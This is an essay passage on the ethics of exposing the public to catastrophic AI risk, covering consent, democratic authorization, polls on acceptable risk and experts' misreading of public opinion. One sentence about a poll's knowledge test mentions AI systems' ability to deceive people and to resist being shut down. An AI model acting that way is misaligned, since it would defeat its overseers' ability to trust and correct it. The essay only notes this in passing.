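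Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a risk, independently of everyone else. In a city of a million people, the chance that all of them agree is about 37%. Among eight billion people it is effectively zero, so requiring everyone's consent would let one person decide for all the others. Even medicine doesn't require this when it treats whole populations. For example, cities add fluoride to drinking water without getting the consent of everyone who drinks it.

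### Why a right against risk would stop the traffic

Philosophers who take individual rights most seriously have struggled to account for risk. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a person's rights as a boundary around her. Nozick rejected two simple rules for crossing it, one allowing any crossing as long as the victim is fully compensated and the other forbidding any crossing to which she has not agreed beforehand.

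Nozick's main argument against the first rule was that it would make people afraid. Someone who hears that a neighbor collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbor was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. People who are frightened but never attacked get no compensation, so Nozick thought the public had a legitimate interest in banning such acts. A fund for the victims of AI-assisted attacks would also leave these people uncompensated.

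The second rule requires prior consent, which can be impossible or prohibitively expensive to get, often because nobody knows who the victim will be. A driver can't ask permission of every pedestrian he might hit, and an airline can't ask everyone who lives under its routes. Nozick compared running trains with forcing a passerby to play Russian roulette, using a gun with one bullet and so many chambers that the two are equally dangerous. People allow trains because they are valuable enough to justify the risk, but someone has to decide which activities are, and Nozick conceded that without a government nobody is in a position to do so.

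Nozick could not see a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to separate risks that violate someone's rights from risks that don't. The obvious way is to count only risks whose expected harm is above some limit, but he argued that the tradition has no such limit for harms that are certain to happen, since it holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is also an expected loss of one cent.

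A right against all risk would forbid almost everything people do, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), examined two replies. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and the other allows people to infringe the right if they pay compensation. He found serious practical difficulties with both, and concluded that the problem seems to defeat such a right unless there is an adequate account of the threshold.

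In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) held that people have claims against others not to be harmed, but she was unwilling to rely on a similar claim against mere risk. In one of her cases, she plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun turns out to have no bullet under the firing pin. She could see no harm to him, but she thought her act was still wrong because it imposed a high risk on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible.

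The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein disagrees with Thomson, arguing in *Is risk a harm?* that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes one on them makes them worse off. On her view, people exposed to AI risk have a complaint even before any disaster. It is less clear on Thomson's view that a developer needs their permission to impose a small risk for a good reason.

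In another, more useful case of Thomson's, a landowner clearing his property throws a log onto the public highway, and a man who walks that way every morning sees it in time. The danger to him is small but has no definite size, because a fall could bruise him, break his arm or kill him. Thomson thought the crucial fact was that dumping logs there is illegal, partly because the danger would be much greater if everyone did it. She wrote that the landowner would have done nothing wrong if the town had set aside that stretch of road for dumping, even though the man walked there every day.

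A community can permit a risk that no individual would be entitled to impose alone. AI developers need similar permission, since they can't get everyone's consent. Thomson's walker presumably lived in the town and had some part in making its rules, but most people exposed to frontier AI have no comparable part in making the rules that govern it.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the position that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, though others can sometimes override it. The problem, he says, is to determine when they may do so.

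Hansson doesn't think we should choose between risks by adding up the expected harm and picking the smaller total. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or he can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he sends the repairman and 10 if he releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman in, because it would be unfair to him.

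He then works through five rules, each meant to repair the one before.

| Others may expose a person to a risk only if... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to someone outweighs it | A factory's neighbors can bear all the pollution while other people get most of the money |
| a greater benefit to her outweighs it | Any pedestrian could stop all traffic |
| she benefits in that way, or several people share the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | People near one factory can't trade risks with people near a different one |
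| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society |
| that system is also equitable | Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail |

Driving satisfies the fifth rule fairly well because most people drive, or at least buy things that came by road, and drivers are pedestrians too when they leave their cars. Frontier AI does worse because the risk is imposed mostly in one direction. A farmer in Malawi can't impose a comparable risk on Anthropic's investors, who, according to Common Dreams, expect a valuation near $2 trillion. He may still gain a great deal if a cheap AI system diagnoses his daughter's illness in a village without a doctor. A developer could therefore strengthen its case by ensuring that people like him share in the benefits.

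Sharing the benefits works only if people survive to receive them. Common Dreams points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for a harm afterwards. Madeleine Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. The proposal would treat the risk of an engineered pandemic differently from the risk of a stolen database. It would need limits, though, because drivers also risk killing people, a harm nobody can repair.

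Someone still has to apply Hansson's rule. An economist could estimate who gains from AI and by how much, but people will disagree about what share is fair, and a company's own view that it has been generous won't reassure others.

### Three kinds of agreement

Actual consent means that each person exposed to a risk agrees to it. Hypothetical consent means that each would agree if informed and reasonable. Democratic authorization means that the exposed people, or representatives they can remove, decide by a common procedure, and the decision binds those who voted against it.

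Hansson rejects actual consent as a general test because everyone could block everyone else. One person would veto her neighbor's car and the neighbor would veto her coal fire, creating what he calls "a society of stalemates".

Hypothetical consent has an obvious attraction for specialists, who can work out what people would agree to without asking them. Hansson's objection is that reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. Imagine that a new AI system will kill everyone at once with probability p, and will otherwise give everyone ten more years of life. A person with L years left who cares only about her expected lifespan should accept the gamble if

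p × L < (1 − p) × 10, which is the same as p < 10 / (L + 10).

Under the formula, a ten-year-old with 70 years left should accept a risk of up to 12.5%, a 40-year-old with 40 years left up to 20%, and an 80-year-old with eight years left up to about 56%. Someone whose rule is to avoid the worst outcome should refuse the risk, however small. So should many people who care about their grandchildren or the survival of humanity, which the formula leaves out. A specialist who says what risk reasonable people would accept has to choose one of these attitudes for everyone.

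The legal philosopher Charles Fried thought people would agree to a pool of ordinary risks, in which each person may endanger others a little in pursuit of his own ends and lets them do the same to him. Nozick objected that some children die of those risks before they get any comparable benefit from the pool.

Whether a child killed by a car has a decisive complaint depends on whether the risk must be justified before or after anyone knows who will die. Beforehand, every child may gain on balance from living in a society with cars, but afterwards one of them has lost everything. Holm defends the later viewpoint as tenable in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), while admitting that it seems to forbid many valuable activities. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left who had gained from the risk in the long run, so from the later viewpoint the risk from AI is much harder to justify than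 the risk from cars.

Democratic authorization seems the best of the three for a risk that everyone shares, because it requires neither unanimity nor guesses about what other people would say. But it protects each person much less than a patient's right to refuse treatment does, since someone who votes no and loses still bears the risk. She can usually try again at the next election, but that doesn't help if the disaster comes first. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for irreversible risks, and perhaps to prohibit some of them however large the majority in favor.

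### Who belongs to the public at risk

Who counts as the public at risk depends on the kind of harm. It is mainly the patients and staff in an AI-assisted attack on one hospital's records, and probably everyone in an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. The public at risk has to include the people who might be harmed, because nobody knows in advance who will be.

Political theorists have a principle for giving people at risk a say. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to a Roman law maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to the democratic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Warren also notes that the principle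 often conflicts with the standard view that people get a vote because they are members of a particular state.

As the political theorist Robert Goodin interprets it, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. His paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* argues that who is affected depends on what is being decided, which depends in turn on who sets the agenda. Suppose the US Congress is choosing between two ways of testing AI models for bias in American courts. Either choice would probably not affect Kenyans, but Congress could have debated a worldwide limit on dangerous models instead, which would affect them a great deal, and they had no part in choosing the agenda. Goodin therefore included everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

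Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the all-affected principle. Its main rival gives a vote to those who are subject to a law, rather than to everyone it affects, so mostly Americans would have a say in American AI law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) try to put that view in its best form in *Enfranchising all subjected*, and find that it still has serious difficulties unless the all-affected principle supplements it. The dispute matters less than usual for AI catastrophe, because everyone could die, so including everyone is not a far-fetched extension of the all-affected principle.

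Foreigners are the clearest case of people exposed to a risk without a vote on it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to a global risk. Fung and Gray observe that outsiders can have a profound interest in a state's decisions but no democratic way to influence them. Dividing voters by territory roughly matched voters to the people affected when people mostly affected their neighbors, but it does this poorly for software that companies sell across the world.

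Children can't give informed consent, so parents normally decide for them. But in medicine, parents usually may not enroll a healthy child in a dangerous experiment for other people's benefit. By analogy, adults who vote on AI risk should count children's interests as seriously as their own. Older voters may find this hard if they expect to gain from new medicines soon. Lowering the voting age would give some teenagers a say, but younger children would still depend on adults.

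Future people can't vote, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who never comes to exist has lost anything. The case is simpler if people survive but lose control of their future to AI, because later generations would live with a choice they had no part in. At most, they can have a representative, such as an official with the power to delay irreversible decisions.

The last test is a case in which a majority accepts a risk that falls mainly on a minority. Suppose 80 people will gain from a new AI system and 20 dialysis patients will bear nearly all the danger, because the system makes it easier to attack their clinic. If each person has one vote, the group approves the system 80 to 20. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether people's votes should count in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Under that rule, if each patient has five times as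 much at stake as each of the others, the patients win 100 to 80.

Weighting votes would require an estimate of who stands to lose what, so the specialists who made the estimate would be deciding the result. A limit on what the majority may do seems safer. Goodin (2011) argued in *Democratically Binding* that even in an ideal world where everyone could vote, there should be limits on what they could vote about. One limit could be Hansson's demand for an equitable system, and another could be a cap on the danger to any individual, like the one the British safety regulator uses. Either would protect the patients regardless of what the other 80 wanted.

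### The people a veto would hurt

Refusing a risk also harms people. Roughly 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. People in poor countries might also lose a chance to become much richer. Those who die waiting for a medicine never agreed to wait, and a healthy majority that refused AI out of fear would be imposing that risk on a sick minority.

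This objection is serious, and the uncertainty of the cures does little to answer it, because the catastrophe is uncertain too. Part of the reply is that the sick are among the affected public and should have a say along with everyone else. The argument from the four premises supports giving people a share in the decision, which they can use to accept the risk.

Some philosophers hold that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. Thomson holds that people have a claim not to be harmed but no claim to be saved. On that view, a developer that delays a model does not violate the rights of a patient the model might have cured. The distinction does less to justify a government that forces the delay, because the government would be stopping someone else from rescuing the patient.

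Even if the distinction is unconvincing, a year's delay that leads to six million deaths is worth it if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.075 percentage points, or one in 1,300. This counts only the eight billion people now alive. If Hubinger's 10% is even roughly right, a year of useful safety work could easily achieve that reduction. A year in which nobody made AI any safer would lead to six million deaths with no reduction in risk. So the objection is much stronger against an indefinite or idle delay than against a short one used for safety work.

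The companies would also lose money, but their claim to compensation is weaker. Nozick thought that society might owe compensation to someone with epilepsy whom it forbids to drive, because he might never have hurt anyone and he loses a great deal. But Nozick did not think that a factory's neighbors must compensate its owner for stopping him from using a very dangerous process.

### If only one country stops

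Another objection is that the public has a right to refuse but that refusing would be pointless. If voters in one country stop their most careful developers, developers elsewhere will build the same systems with fewer precautions. Suppose that the leading company would create a 1% chance of catastrophe and its foreign rival a 3% chance, and that only the first company to build the system creates any risk. A vote to stop the leader would then triple the danger to everyone, including the voters.

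If those figures were right, a sensible public would vote to let the leader continue, so the objection is a poor reason to deny the public a vote. The figures are also difficult to check, and every developer has a motive to believe that its rivals are the reckless ones. Saeri and colleagues connect their experts' forecasts with moral hazard, in which people take more risk because others bear the harm, and they say competition discourages precaution. Moral hazard better explains why developers would risk cyberattacks than why they would risk extinction, which would kill their executives too.

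Common Dreams answers that countries solve problems of this kind with agreements and inspections, such as those under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. AI may even be fairly easy to monitor, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and training a frontier model takes an enormous data center. But no such agreement exists yet. The piece criticizes President Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping for producing only a channel for communicating about AI incidents. That is slightly unfair, because the two governments also agreed to continue a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported, though a dialogue is much weaker than inspections. Until a firmer agreement exists, voters who want to stop a domestic developer have to consider what its competitors will do.

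### No one to ask

No election is open to everyone exposed to the risks of frontier AI. Most of these people can't vote in the United States or China, and many can't vote in a free election anywhere. A critic can fairly object that a right to be consulted about the risks means little if nobody is able to consult everyone exposed to them.

If there is no electorate to decide which AI risks are acceptable, the companies don't gain the authority to decide, just as a victim's family doesn't gain the right to punish a suspect when there is no court. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs a program on global AI risk at the Canadian think tank CIGI, wrote in *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?* that a few people in a handful of companies lack the legitimacy to decide for all humanity which risks are worth taking. He did not want to halt all AI development, but he thought developers should hold off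 on systems capable of global catastrophe until they had shown them to be reliably safe. He also admitted that agreeing on a legitimate process would be "extremely challenging".

Authorization comes in degrees. A limit set by an elected parliament has more authority than one set by a company's board, and a limit negotiated by many governments has more still, especially if poorer countries helped to write it. None of these would satisfy Goodin, and the negotiated limit would have less authority if some of those governments didn't answer to their own people. Still, an American legislature that consulted other countries and capped the danger to any one group would have done something for the people it can't give a vote. A developer acting under such a limit could not claim that everyone had agreed to the risk, but the decision to impose it would no longer be the developer's alone.

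## What level of AI risk the public says it would accept

A legislature that wanted to set such a limit could begin by asking people how much risk they would accept. Pollsters rarely ask this directly. They usually ask whether people worry about AI or want the government to regulate it, but someone can worry about a risk and still think it is worth taking. The main exception is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which presented 933 Australians with several trade-offs in 2025.

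### What 933 Australians said

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the survey's main results. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, worked on the survey and argues for stronger regulation of AI.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% agree |
| A 10-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support it |
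| A 50-year delay | A majority supports it |
| A 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half refuse |
| Fear of too little regulation or too much | 74% too little, 26% too much |
| Managing risks or driving innovation | 72% choose managing risks |
| Trust in technology companies to ensure AI is safe | 23% |

Noetel paraphrases the questions and does not say how the researchers recruited respondents. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) attributes the figures to a technical report from November 2025. If the sample was random, chance alone could shift each percentage by about three points, which hardly matters for a majority of 80%, but the wording of the questions could matter much more.

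The delay question shows why, since two respondents with identical values could give opposite answers if they pictured different catastrophes. Suppose again that advanced AI would eventually prevent six million deaths a year, so that a 10-year delay means 60 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million lives on average. A 10-year delay that achieves this cut is clearly worth it, and even a 50-year delay, which means 300 million more deaths, is just worth it. But if a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, the same cut saves only 36 million lives, and any delay longer than six years does more harm than good.

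### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel's main claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect, or 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day but doesn't show his calculation.

He describes the risk of flying as a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and as about 150 deaths a year. If each Dreamliner carries 300 people, five crashes a day would kill about 550,000 people a year, which is roughly 3,650 times 150. He therefore appears to compare yearly deaths in both cases, which avoids the mistake of dividing a yearly AI risk by a risk per flight.

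The rest of the derivation can be reconstructed. Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These match the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and the median AI expert gave 12%. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups' median estimates for extinction from AI were 0.38% and 3%. The reconstruction assumes that extinction kills eight billion people, that any lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years.

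| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from extinction | 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 30 million | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% × 800 million = 14 million | 9% × 800 million = 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | about 590,000 | about 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

Both multiples are so close to Noetel's that he and his colleagues probably did something like this.

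The units match, but the comparison is still strange because an aviation safety standard limits the danger of each flight, while the yearly death toll also depends on how many people fly. If air travel doubled and stayed just as safe per flight, AI would look half as bad by comparison, even though its risk hadn't changed. It makes more sense to compare the risks to one person. By the superforecasters' figures, each person's yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 13,500. A person would have to take about 2,200 flights a year, or six a day, to run the same risk from flying. For someone who takes four flights a year, AI is about 550 times as dangerous as flying.

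The result also depends heavily on how many people a catastrophe kills. In the same research group's Delphi study of AI risks, which MIT summarizes, a million deaths count as catastrophic. A 2% chance of a million deaths by 2100 comes to about 270 expected deaths a year, less than twice aviation's total. About two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from their extinction estimate, the hardest forecast to check.

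Noetel's broader point still holds, because a risk 550 times that of flying is far from the aviation standard. But Australians did not choose the numerical risk level. Few of the 94% can have known the odds of dying on a flight. They know that planes seem very safe and want AI to be very safe too, which is reasonable, and they give up nothing by saying so in a survey. A regulator applying the standard would also have to decide what amount of chatbot use to compare with one flight.

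### Refusing one chance in a hundred

The question about a 1% risk is more informative, because it offers people something in return. As with the gamble on ten extra years of life, someone with 40 years left who cares only about her expected lifespan should accept a risk p of immediate death when

(1 − p) × 60 > 40, which is the same as p < 1/3.

At a 1% risk, accepting gives her an expected 59.4 years, a gain of more than 19. Half of the sample refused at that level, so they were evidently not reasoning as she does.

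Impatience can't explain most of the difference. The extra 20 years come at the end of her life, so she may care less about them, but if she values each year 3% less than the one before, her limit only falls to about 16%.

Doubt about the benefit would explain her refusal only if it were almost total, because she should still accept a 1% risk if she thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the extra years will arrive. It is more plausible that she doubts the stated risk. A pollster can tell people to assume that the risk is 1%, but most of this sample did not trust the companies that would be running it, and someone who suspects the true figure is 40% should refuse.

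Concern for other people explains less than you might expect. Everyone who might die in the catastrophe would also get the extra years if it didn't happen, so adding up everyone's life expectancy gives about the same answer as counting one person's. Children have more to lose, but the same formula gives a limit of 22% for a ten-year-old with 70 years left. Someone might still be willing to risk their own life but think they have no right to risk a stranger's.

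Future generations make a bigger difference. If she considers extinction more than about 50 times as bad as the loss of living people's remaining years, she should refuse a 1% risk of it. That isn't an extreme weight for someone who hopes humanity will last for thousands of years, or who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

Some of the people who refused probably ignored the number. Rottenstreich and Hsee's subjects barely distinguished a 1% chance of an electric shock from a 99% chance, and a global catastrophe is much more upsetting to think about than a shock. Researchers could test this by asking separate groups whether they would accept a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. If about half of each group refused, they would be rejecting the gamble regardless of its odds. They might be making an error about probability, or they might have thought it through and decided that nobody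 should risk such an outcome at all. Interviewers would have to ask them for their reasons.

If the 50% who did not refuse the offer accepted it, rather than merely saying they were unsure, then at least 44% of the sample both accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe and were among the 94% who wanted AI to be as safe as flying (94 + 50 − 100 = 44). They aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because people may reasonably accept more danger for an enormous benefit than for an ordinary product. But a regulator looking for a threshold could take one in 30 million from one of their answers and at least one in 100 from the other, which is at least 300,000 times as high. This comparison doesn't account for whether each risk is per flight, per year or once and for all.

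### The Future of Life Institute's poll

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of a survey of 2,000 American adults by the firm Bryson Gillette. The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Bryson Gillette contacted people by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the sample to match the population.

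Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI before they answered. Expert-level AI can pursue complex goals by itself and match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI far exceeds the best people at almost every mental task.

| View of how AI should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or only once developers have confirmed that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
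| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that AI was safe. Respondents also saw good reasons to develop expert-level AI, such as curing diseases (83%).

Given the sponsor's position, the wording respondents read deserves a close look. The description of superhuman AI mentions both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which seems fair. It adds that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which might have alarmed people. But few respondents expected such a rapid transition, so this sentence probably didn't slant the results much.

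A bigger problem is that waiting for proof of safety sounds as if it has no downside. The answer mentions no patients who would go without a cure and no length of delay, whereas the Australian question at least specified ten years. It also doesn't specify how much proof would be enough, so someone who wants a 1% risk reduced to 0.1% and someone who will accept no risk at all can both choose it.

Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever they read. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so some people must have supported both. On another question, 66% of all respondents said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% said it was a bad one. A few of the 23% may have thought extinction too far-fetched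 to count, and others may have been confused by the negative wording.

Bryson Gillette reports that people who know more about AI are more cautious. It tested respondents on what current systems can do, and found that 72% of high scorers were in the most cautious group on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. The test included AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so people who had followed news about AI's dangers would have scored better, and the gap may not show that information makes people more careful. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favor.

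Many of the people at risk would give specialists a large part in the decision, which is the poll's most surprising result for the dispute over authority. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the leading answers were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth overall, although respondents who scored low on the knowledge test put them first. The question combines judging how dangerous AI is with deciding whether the danger is worth it, so a person could choose scientists because she trusts them to judge the danger, without considering who should decide whether to accept it.

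### How much the choice of answers matters

Research by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organization, shows how easily a pollster can produce a majority through the choice of answers. In one study, participants rated strict rules that might slow innovation, minimal rules that left more to the market, and "a balanced approach" that would protect people but still allow innovation (Minderoo Foundation, 2025). The balanced approach was the clear favorite, as a balanced option would be on almost any subject. The foundation surveyed 2,010 Australians the following January, and most again preferred balance, but 69% chose strict rules when that option was removed (Minderoo Foundation, 2026).

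The 69% figure shows which way people lean when they have to give something up, though the preference for balance shows that many would rather not. SARA's figures of 74% and 72% also come from questions with only two answers, so they probably include many people who would have chosen a middle option if given one.

Support for delay varies in a similar way. A poll by Resolve Political Monitor found that 31% of Australians wanted AI development to slow down and another 10% wanted it to pause, according to VOV's *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*, a Vietnamese report. That total of 41% is about half the 80% who supported a 10-year delay in SARA. Both results can be right, because SARA's respondents were told that the delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by nine-tenths. Someone who sees no point in a delay by itself may accept one that reduces the risk that much. But governments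 can't yet promise such a reduction, so SARA's 80% is best read as support for a delay on the condition that it works.

Mentioning extinction also makes people more likely to think about it. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next century, without suggesting any. It estimated that about 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. When the pollster Roy Morgan asked Australians about extinction from AI in October 2025, 25% saw a risk of it within two decades. The countries and questions differ, so the gap is only suggestive. In the Australian poll, 65% thought AI creates more problems than it solves, but their most common reasons were that it weakens critical thinking (20%) and gets things wrong (19%).

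### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Because people had to choose, they couldn't call every message important.

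Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers that don't connect to their own lives. The test can't distinguish between them, but the third fits the results best. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and when children came up in focus groups, participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide. People seem able to think about death when they can picture how it would happen.

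None of this measures how much risk people would accept. A woman can refuse a 1% chance of extinction and still be more likely to write to her senator about her son's job, because she can foresee that danger and thinks the senator might act on it. The ranking is also relative, so people may still have worried about the theme in last place. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of respondents are concerned about losing control of AI.

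The test helps explain why large majorities for caution have had so little effect. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The researchers argue that when voters care little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy. A government could ignore the 80% who would support a long delay and lose few votes. The researchers want to change this by campaigning on jobs and children, which might produce better AI laws. But mobilizing voters over teenagers' use of chatbots would not show how much catastrophic risk those voters would allow.

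### Whether using AI means accepting the risk

The second of the Minderoo Foundation's national surveys found that Australians' use of AI had risen in six months while their concern stayed high (Calabrese, 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*). A skeptic might still say that people show what they really think by using AI. In the Resolve poll, 87% of Australians aged 18 to 34 used it, and in the American poll, 46% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly.

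People's use of AI is poor evidence that they accept its catastrophic risks. A student who gives up her chatbot loses all of its benefits and reduces the chance of a catastrophe by essentially nothing, because the company will train its next model anyway. She can use the product and vote to restrict the company without contradiction, just as a driver can use a fast road and vote for a lower speed limit. Use is better evidence that people accept risks that fall mainly on the user, such as bad advice or lost privacy. SARA's respondents gave privacy as the main thing that stops people using AI (57%), ahead of distrust of the companies (32%).

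AI users seem less worried than non-users. Among users, 23% told Resolve that AI was endangering humanity and society, compared with 60% of non-users. Using AI may have reassured them, or the most worried people may have avoided it. Even if familiarity is the cause, good experiences with today's chatbots are little evidence about whether a much more capable system would stay under control.

### What a legislature could take from the answers

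Most respondents had probably never thought about trading a chance of catastrophe for extra years of life until a pollster asked them, but people will give an opinion anyway. In an experiment from 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it. Answers about AI risk are better grounded, since people do have real feelings about death, technology companies and their grandchildren. But those feelings don't correspond to a specific level of acceptable risk, so a different question can easily produce a different number.

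The general direction of the answers is more reliable. Polls with different sponsors in two countries found that far more people feared too little control of AI than too much. Resolve asked Australians about AI without mentioning what a delay would achieve, and 81% wanted rules to control its development. Elected politicians could fairly take this as permission to be stricter, and companies would struggle to find a poll in which the public had accepted the risks the companies are running. But politicians could not fairly claim that the public had chosen a legal limit of "1%" or "as safe as flying".

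Better surveys could narrow the range of estimates of how much risk the public would accept. Researchers could tell people how many would die in the catastrophe, give different groups different odds, describe what would be lost if AI were delayed, and repeat the survey with the same respondents a month later. They would still have only a few minutes to decide how much risk everyone else should face.

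## How experts misjudge what the public wants

Polls don't produce a usable limit on risk, so whoever sets one has to guess what people would accept. Specialists often make such guesses, as when an engineer says the public will calm down once it understands the tests. These guesses can be wrong, but people can easily confuse this mistake with other conflicts between experts and the public. Suppose a committee of experts is considering whether hospitals may use a new AI model.

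| Situation | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and the public disagree | The committee would allow the model and most patients would not | Ask both groups the same question |
| Experts are wrong about the facts | The model makes twice as many dangerous errors as the committee expected | Compare the forecast with the results |
| Experts are wrong about what the public wants | The committee thinks patients want fewer errors, but they mainly want someone to be liable for them | Ask the committee to predict the patients' answers, then ask the patients |

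Experts misjudge the public only when they hold a false belief about what people want. An expert can disagree with the public and still describe its views accurately, just as a politician can knowingly vote for an unpopular tax. For example, an expert who thought people ranked nuclear power as very risky because they overestimated its yearly deaths would have misjudged them, since League of Women Voters members and students gave it the lowest yearly death toll of any hazard on the list.

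### What technical training leaves out

A virologist who tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon learns about the model and viruses, but not about how much danger a bus driver in Leeds would accept in exchange for better medicines. She would have to ask him, and her training doesn't make her any better at guessing his answer.

She may even be at a disadvantage if most of the people she discusses AI with are colleagues. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira looked for it among influential but unelected people in American politics. *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten percentage points, and those who strongly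 opposed it underestimated support by about as much. The effect was no stronger among people whose trusted news sources were more insular, Furnas says in the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*.

Training also affects how specialists explain disagreement. When a shopper objects to genetically modified food, a geneticist may put the objection down to ignorance, because the most obvious difference between them is that the geneticist knows more genetics. The geneticist also has methods for finding out whether a food is toxic, so she may treat every objection as a question about toxicity, even when the shopper is asking who makes money from the food.

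Doctors can badly misjudge what their patients want, even though they know the disease and meet the patients in person. In *Patients' Preferences Matter*, Al Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn (2012) cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did.

### Sheep on the fells

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, is a well-known study of experts and the people they advise. It draws on long interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, about how government scientists treated them after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

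In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned farmers in some areas from moving or slaughtering sheep, and scientists said confidently that the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could cope with a ban that short, because few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Within three months the government reduced the number of restricted farms in Cumbria from about 500 to 150, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

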